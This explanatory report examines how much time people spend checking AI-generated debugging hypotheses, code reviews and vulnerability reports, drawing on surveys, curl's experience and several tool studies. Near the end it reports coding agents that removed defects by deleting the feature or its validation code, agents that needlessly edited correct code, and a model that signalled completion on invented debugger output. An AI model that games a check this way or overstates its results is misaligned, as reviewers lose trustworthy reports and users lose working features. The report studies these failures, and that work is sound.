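*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, all with code-review experience. The survey asked about code from both colleagues and strangers. Among respondents, 60.7% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

Most respondents were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project and evidence beyond the automatic tests, and if a person would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls on the reviewer when these are missing "reviewability debt". They treat this as separate from correctness because a correct change can still be hard to review. In the break-even model, missing evidence raises both the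 confirmation time and the refutation time.

If the developer who raised the connection pool to 50 had needed to include evidence that the pool was too small, they would probably have found the held lock while collecting it. Asking the author for evidence can therefore keep some wrong diagnoses from reaching a reviewer, as well as shifting work from the reviewer to the author.

The survey records what reviewers say they do, partly in response to invented scenarios, but there is some sign that projects have become more defensive in practice. In a study of 294 repositories cited by Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If that estimate is right, newcomers whose work is sound probably bear some of the burden.

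Practitioners' public writing is much more divided than these percentages suggest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on a sample of 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims and attached a quotation to each label, and the researchers then built a causal theory by hand. The theory has 26 factors, such as review load, code quality and reviewer skill, and 67 links between them, three of which practitioners dispute. Its main idea is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on a team's expertise and how it organises its reviews.

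This theory describes what people argue, and the researchers offer it as something to test. They deliberately searched for articles on both sides, so the number of articles behind a claim is weak evidence of how common the experience is. Some of the articles may be AI-written, and others come from companies with products to sell.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked how AI affected both their speed and the value of their work. One value question was how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer on speed was 3 times as fast with AI, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected a gap like this because people use AI for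 tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building a dashboard that would take a lot of programming without AI but matters little to the project.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains:

- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.
- Two of the value questions should have produced equivalent answers but didn't.
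- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its first trial, in which developers felt faster while working more slowly, and lowered their answers accordingly. They may also do different work.
- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

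METR still considers the typical answers plausible. But like the trial results, these are net figures, so they don't isolate the cost of checking. Someone who reports a twofold gain should already have subtracted the time they spent on wrong answers, but they can subtract only the time they remember.

### Why frustration is not a measure of minutes

The 66% figure shows that the experience is common, but not how often each developer has it or how long it lasts. A developer who gets one almost-right answer a month and spots the mistake in five minutes can tick the same box as one who loses an hour a day.

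Frustration can also rise while a tool improves. Suppose a developer asks an AI four questions a day and two of the answers are wrong. A year later the AI is right 80% of the time, but the developer asks 20 questions a day, so four answers are wrong. The developer now gets twice as many wrong answers, even though the tool is probably saving them more time.

The most harmful errors may cause no frustration when they happen. The developer who raises the pool limit sees the timeouts stop and is pleased with the tool. People can't report errors like these in a survey unless they find out about them.

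### Vulnerability reports sent to curl

The curl project provides a better account of the time involved. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security vulnerability to the project, and Stenberg has written publicly about these reports for years.

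A vulnerability report is a debugging hypothesis that some code misbehaves on a certain input and that an attacker could use this to do harm. The sender may have spent a few minutes with an AI tool, but if the report is wrong, the maintainers have to refute it properly. They can't ignore unlikely reports, because one of them might describe a real vulnerability. The break-even formula doesn't apply directly, because the maintainers weren't looking for this fault and would otherwise have spent the time on something else.

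In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. The remaining 75% or so were wrong without being obvious slop, though Stenberg often suspected that AI was involved in those too. Three or four of the seven people on the security team worked on each report, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours.

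At half an hour each, that is 1.5 to 2 hours per report. With a 5% hit rate, there are 19 wrong reports for every correct one, so the team spent roughly 30 to 40 hours refuting wrong reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. These are one person's estimates from memory, and they cover human mistakes as well as AI ones. But unlike the surveys, they give a rough time for refuting reports that a project actually received.

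### The end of the bounty

Curl had run a bug bounty since 2019, paying people who found vulnerabilities. By July 2025, the programme had led to 81 genuine finds and paid out over $90,000, and Stenberg had considered it a success. The average award was about $1,100, so a report with a 1% chance of earning that much was worth about $11. That is a poor return on two days of careful research but a decent one on five minutes with a chatbot.

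In a conference talk that LWN covered, Stenberg described other ways he had first tried to discourage bad reports. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well, because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat.

In January 2026, curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and the project stopped paying bounties at the end of the month. The Stack reports that the program paid over $100,000 in total for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so only about six of those came from its last half-year or so.

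AI was already finding real faults during this period. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news article in which Stenberg said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Presumably the senders had checked the AI's output first or had better tools.

### When the reports improved

The project moved its reporting to GitHub for a while, then returned to HackerOne in March. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. daily.dev's summary of the piece gives a confirmation rate of about 15% to 16%. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Simon Willison, *The pressure*, 2026).

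| Reports to curl | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | About 2 | At least 7 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | About 15% |
| Confirmed reports per week | 0.1 | About 1 |
| Other reports per week | 1.9 | About 6 |
| Other reports for each confirmed one | 19 | Just under 6 |

(The last three rows are calculations from the first two, and the spring column combines the confirmation rate from April with the volume from May.)

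For each confirmed vulnerability, maintainers now received less than a third as many reports that were not vulnerabilities. But the total volume had grown so much that the weekly number of such reports had roughly tripled. They were probably also harder to assess, since Stenberg describes the new reports as long and very detailed. Many were still useful. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug that was not a security risk.

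Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after the money, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend in dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Better AI models seem a more likely cause in all of them.

Even experienced maintainers can find it hard to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. In his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg mentions a report that he first confirmed as a vulnerability and then reclassified as an ordinary bug.

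### What the correct reports brought

A curl release planned for 14 October 2026 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). He rated one high severity, the first since 2023, so the project brought the release forward. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced from 2019 to July 2025. The posts don't include a count of those AI found, but since almost every report involved AI, it probably contributed to most.

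Correct reports also take time, because somebody has to confirm the vulnerability, fix it, write a public notice and prepare a release. In April, Stenberg said in a remark recorded by Willison that he was spending hours a day on security reports, and in May he wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours. Much of that time went to confirming and fixing vulnerabilities, so the total overstates the time spent refuting AI mistakes.

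The maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports for all of July. They used some of the time to review waiting features and improve the documentation. A count of hours per report leaves out this postponed work. Stenberg says the maintainers felt relieved within days. No emergency came up, though he couldn't yet tell whether the delay in handling reports had left users exposed.

### Forty-five reports at once

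In November, curl received a batch of reports from a known source. It had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service from Anthropic that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The first results claimed 45 vulnerabilities, each with a program to reproduce the problem and many with a suggested fix. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict on OSS-Scanner's 45 reports | Number | Share |
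|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The hit rate is therefore 11% for the hypothesis that curl has a vulnerability, but 91% for the hypothesis that it has a fault. Most of the wrong reports correctly identified a fault but overstated how much it mattered. A maintainer can quickly confirm a fault by running a program that reproduces it. To judge whether the fault is a vulnerability, the maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could ever trigger it and what they would gain. The answer also depends on what the project counts as a vulnerability, and curl had recently raised its requirements for the low-severity level.

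The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl code that was already correct. A maintainer who trusted the explanation and applied the patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

The curl team worked hard for several days to reach a first verdict on all 45 reports. Stenberg complains that AI reports are far too long, even for simple problems, and that human reports are still much more concise. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing. The bugs were real, but no user had ever run into most of them, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme if later batches were equally trivial.

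## Tests of ways to make wrong hypotheses cheaper to reject

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce the work of checking besides the reproducing programs that came with OSS-Scanner's reports. In terms of the break-even formula, a tool can shorten the refutation time, raise the hit rate, or hold back answers that are probably wrong so that nobody has to refute them. Each takes extra time or computing, or loses some correct answers.

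### Showing the experiments behind a fix

AutoSD, a debugging tool from 2023, makes a language model keep the kind of logbook that Zeller recommends. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging*, describe how it works:

1. The model receives the faulty function, a failing test, the error message and any bug report.
2. It states a hypothesis, predicts what an experiment will show if the hypothesis is right, and writes the experiment. This is either a debugger command that stops the program at a chosen line and prints a value, or a small edit followed by the failing test.
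3. A debugger runs the experiment and returns the real result.
4. The model judges the hypothesis supported, rejected or undecided. It then either signals that it has finished or tries another hypothesis, for up to three rounds.
5. The model writes a fix. The developer can read every round, including the rejected hypotheses.

This record lets a reviewer who doubts the hypothesis start by checking whether the printed value supports the conclusion, instead of having to think of an experiment and run it.

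Kang and colleagues tested the records on 14 students and six professional developers. Each person reviewed six patches from a set of 12, with AutoSD's record for a random three of them. All 12 patches made the failing test pass, but four were wrong. People judged the patches more accurately with the record for five of the six real bugs. The paper's figure of 83% is this share of bugs, not a share of judgements. Accuracy rose for two of the six artificial bugs and fell for one. Only about five people reviewed each patch with the record and about five without it. Review times did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that the records help people reject wrong patches faster.

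Participants who saw one bad explanation from AutoSD were better at recognising that the patch was wrong, even though participants rated the explanation unhelpful. The model had tried to inspect a line that the failing test never reached, then attributed the failure to the test, and finally wrote a patch that had little to do with its explanation. In another case the explanation did harm, because the participants who misjudged the patch had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

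When the researchers let the model make up the debugger's output instead of running its experiments, the share of runs that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The model's signal that it had finished also became misleading. Runs with the signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests when the output was real, but 11 points less likely when it was invented.

AutoSD took over nine minutes to produce ten patches, compared with two minutes for the same model without experiments. If the developer in the earlier one-hour example had to wait the extra seven minutes, refuting a wrong hypothesis would have to take about 14 minutes instead of 25 to keep the break-even hit rate at 37%. Current agents are far more capable and often run code on their own, so AutoSD's repair rates are now mostly of historical interest. The professionals' complaints about its explanations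 may still be relevant. Only one of the six was satisfied with the explanations. The professionals found them too wordy and wanted them connected to what the program was supposed to do.

### Collecting evidence before answering

An AI can find the right cause more often by gathering more evidence before it settles on one. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes an agent that does this by interviewing the user. The agent keeps a list of possible causes and asks about observations that would count against the leading one or distinguish it from a rival. At the end, it can replace its diagnosis with a rival cause only if it can cite evidence that favours the rival.

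They tested the agent on 100 mechanical, electrical and hydraulic problems from technical forums, so the results may not carry over to software. A simulated user answered the agent's questions using the forum discussion, without seeing the solution. A diagnosis scored 100 if it identified the right part and the right failure, and about 75 if it was a near miss, such as the right part with the wrong failure.

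| Method in Marozzo and Liò's test | Questions asked (mean) | Causes considered (mean) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 4.3 | 67.3 |
| Compare explanations first, without asking | 0 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| Explore many lines of reasoning | 2.5 | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Ask up to five questions | 5.0 | 4.5 | 72.3 |
| Full investigating agent | 5.2 | 9.0 | 79.2 |

Asking questions helped, but thinking longer about the same description barely did. Considering more causes wasn't enough either, since the method that considered 21 had the lowest score. Even the full agent often failed to choose the best cause on its own list. Always choosing it would have given an average score of 89.2.

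The researchers also tested the agent on ten cases in which the user suggested a plausible but wrong cause. Its score fell from 80 to 76, and it chose the user's wrong cause in two of the ten. This suggests that it usually kept looking for other causes, but ten cases are very few. The researchers did not run the same test on the simpler methods, so the result doesn't show whether the agent resists misleading suggestions better than those methods do.

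In software, DiagGuard took a similar approach. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a diagnosis tool in which ordinary code first reduces the monitoring data to evidence cards. The model then rejects suspected causes whose problems don't match the timing of the first effect on users.

Questions take the user's time. Ten technically trained people who tried the investigating agent on their own problems preferred it to immediate answers (4.5 out of 5, against 3.0), but rated it much lower for time efficiency (3.0, against 4.8). In the one-hour example, five more minutes of questions must raise the hit rate by about seven percentage points to save as much time as they take.

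### Withholding weak answers

A tool that can't improve an answer may still detect that it is weak. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) looked for warning signs in an October experiment with a simulated espresso machine. Twelve models read the machine's sensors and had up to ten attempts to name which of nine faults it had.

One warning sign was disagreement between a model's first answers when it diagnosed the same fault several times. The models needed 4.85 attempts on average when these answers varied a lot, about as many as guessing and ruling out wrong answers would take, compared with 2.46 when they varied little. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash never showed high disagreement, even though their first diagnosis was wrong 43% of the time.

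The other sign was the quality of the reasoning. A separate model, which wasn't told the true fault, rated how sound each explanation was. Given one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, it would rate the correct one higher about 82% of the time. The researchers then made the agent reconsider its diagnosis before submitting if the explanation scored too low. This raised the share of correct first submissions from 31.6% to 65.3% for one weak model, and helped significantly in two of the three models tested. The agent had only nine possible faults to choose from, so it had few alternatives when told to reconsider, whereas a developer facing a bug has no such list.

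A tool that withholds weak answers also withholds some correct ones. Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 one-hour faults and gets 50 right. A filter withholds 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, so the developer sees 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The share of shown answers that are right rises from 50% to 67%. The developer avoids 30 false leads but must diagnose ten more faults unaided.

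| Time to refute a wrong answer | Average time per fault, all answers shown | Average time per fault, weak answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40.5 min | 44 min |
| 25 minutes | 50.5 min | 48 min |
| 45 minutes | 60.5 min | 52 min |

(As before, asking takes 3 minutes and confirming a correct answer takes 10.)

The same filter saves time when errors are near misses but wastes time when they are easy to spot. Once the AI has produced an answer, showing it saves time on average if its chance of being right is above r / (T + r − c). This threshold is 9%, 33% and 47% for the three rows of the table, respectively.

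*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters on Google's bug-repair agent. The first uses a model to predict from the bug report whether the agent is likely to succeed, and the agent runs only on bugs that pass. The second checks the agent's patches with tests and another model, which writes down what a correct fix should do and then judges the patch against that description. On 174 bugs reported by people, 11% of unfiltered patches passed a hidden test, compared with 35% with both filters and 53% with stricter settings. Reviewers would therefore see about eight failed patches for every successful one without the filters, two with them, and one with the stricter settings. In exchange, the system offered patches for fewer bugs.

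Saying what evidence is missing is more useful than silence. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) used official reports on accidents and vehicle defects to test how well models judge whether an investigation is finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers stated as fact something that the evidence only suggested. It also declared a cause in 17 of 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

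Training a much smaller model on careful investigations reduced such overstatement from 97% of its answers to 35%. The trained model was correctly less likely to reach a conclusion when the researchers removed the evidence for it. But it reached a conclusion in only 45% of the cases that justified one, down from 81% before training. Further training that rewarded the right decision brought this back to 81% but made the model somewhat less sensitive to missing evidence.

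### Using one AI to review another

A filter can also be a full code review by a second AI. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found before or after the change was merged. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of these bugs in its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. On 800 changes from one company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

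Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in about 8%. They were worse at reviewing bug fixes than new features. The researchers suggest that checking whether a fix is plausible may distract agents from other problems the fix introduces.

A reviewer can repeat the author's mistake, as some failures show. In one change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. A second AI that reads the log and the explanation for the nightly import could likewise accept the small connection pool as the cause, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the explanation is right.

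With GPT-5.6 Sol, a second review raised the share of bugs found by only 1.4 to 3 percentage points and doubled the price. Combining three reviews by different models did slightly worse than combining three by the same model, so different models don't necessarily miss different bugs. Running code helped Claude Opus 5 find a few bugs that other models missed. In one case, it installed the development tools and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

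Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, while each change had one known bug. Some of the other comments may describe real bugs that nobody had reported, but someone has to check each one. Suppose 10% of changes contain a bug, and an AI reviewer catches 72% of the bugs but also flags 20% of the sound changes. Out of 100 changes, it would raise about seven correct alarms and 18 false ones. If the false alarms are plausible and slow to refute, developers spend less time finding bugs but more time ruling out bugs that don't exist.

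### Giving a coding agent outside information

A checker can help more if it has information the author lacks. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested this in November with a commercial checker made by her own company. She planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as which parts of a program may use which other parts. Claude models then repaired them, either alone or with the checker's findings, which gave each problem's location and the goal of the repair but no patch.

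| Model in Wynter's test | Repaired, working alone | Repaired, with the checker | Feature removed, working alone | Feature removed, with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 runs | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

(A repair counts only if the code compiles and keeps the feature that the pull request added.)

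The gains were largest for rules that the agents couldn't see in the code. When the problem was visible in the code, the agents repaired it almost every time without help. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, so the experiment shows what agents can do with nearly complete information about known rules, but not that a checker could supply such information about an unknown cause. A general review by GitHub's Copilot, without custom instructions for these projects, did not significantly improve repairs.

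In the runs counted as "feature removed", the agent usually got rid of the defect by deleting a file that the pull request had added. Counting only whether the defect was gone would have put Fable's success rate at 80% when it worked alone. The checker also warned agents when they deleted a file. With that warning turned off, removals rose to 19, 29 and 17 runs for the three models. The warning missed cases in some Python projects where agents kept the file but deleted the part that validated the data.

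Agents can also treat a checker's report as complete. One pull request had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had repaired the defect in all five runs.

Five more pull requests had no defect. When asked to review these and fix any problems, agents working alone edited the code in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in five more. The checker reported no problems, and agents using it made no changes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents with the checker were told only to fix what it reported. But when Copilot reviewed the same correct changes, Haiku and Sonnet each acted on its comments and edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. An agent that acts on a false alarm instead of refuting it can create a new change that someone else has to check.

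### What to deliver with the pool hypothesis

For the nightly import, a long explanation of why 20 connections are too few would give the developer more to read and nothing to test. In their guide to labelling reasoning failures, Riddell and colleagues list six things to consider when judging whether the evidence for a diagnosis is sufficient. Applied to the import, they could become these questions:

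| Item in the checklist | Question about the connection pool |
|---|---|
| Timing | Did any batch hang before the pool filled up? |
| Frequency | Does the import fail on every night with a similar load? |
| Mechanism | What is each of the 20 connections doing? |
| Discriminability | What would look different if a lock were the cause? |
| Provenance | Which log line or query supports each claim? |
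| Granularity | Does the evidence show that the pool is too small, or only that it is full? |

An agent with access to the code and logs can answer some of these at once. It can't find out what the connections were doing on a past night if nobody recorded it, but it can prepare a script that records this the next time the pool fills. Its answer to the developer could then be as short as this:

> The pool fills up, but we don't know why yet. Either 20 connections are too few, or one session is holding a lock that other batches need. At the next stall, the attached script will save the list of connections and what each is waiting for. If most are waiting on one session, we can reject the small-pool explanation and look at what that session was processing. If they are all running queries, the lock explanation is wrong. I wouldn't raise the limit before then, because a larger pool could hide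 either problem.

After the next stall, the developer can open the saved list and rule out the small pool as the cause within minutes. If this cuts the refutation time from 45 minutes to 5 in the one-hour example, the break-even hit rate falls from 51% to 15%. If the developer also has to wait ten more minutes for the agent to prepare the script, the rate is still only 33%. These times are invented, and none of the studies timed reviewers with and without a note of this kind. The import may also fail again before anyone knows the cause, so a team that can't risk another failure might reasonably raise the limit temporarily, provided the script still runs whenever batches begin to queue.

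The agent should also state how to test the eventual fix. With the pool still at 20, the import should finish on a file that contains the malformed record, report that record, and load all the others. A fix that skipped the supplier's whole file would also stop the timeouts, but it would fail this test.
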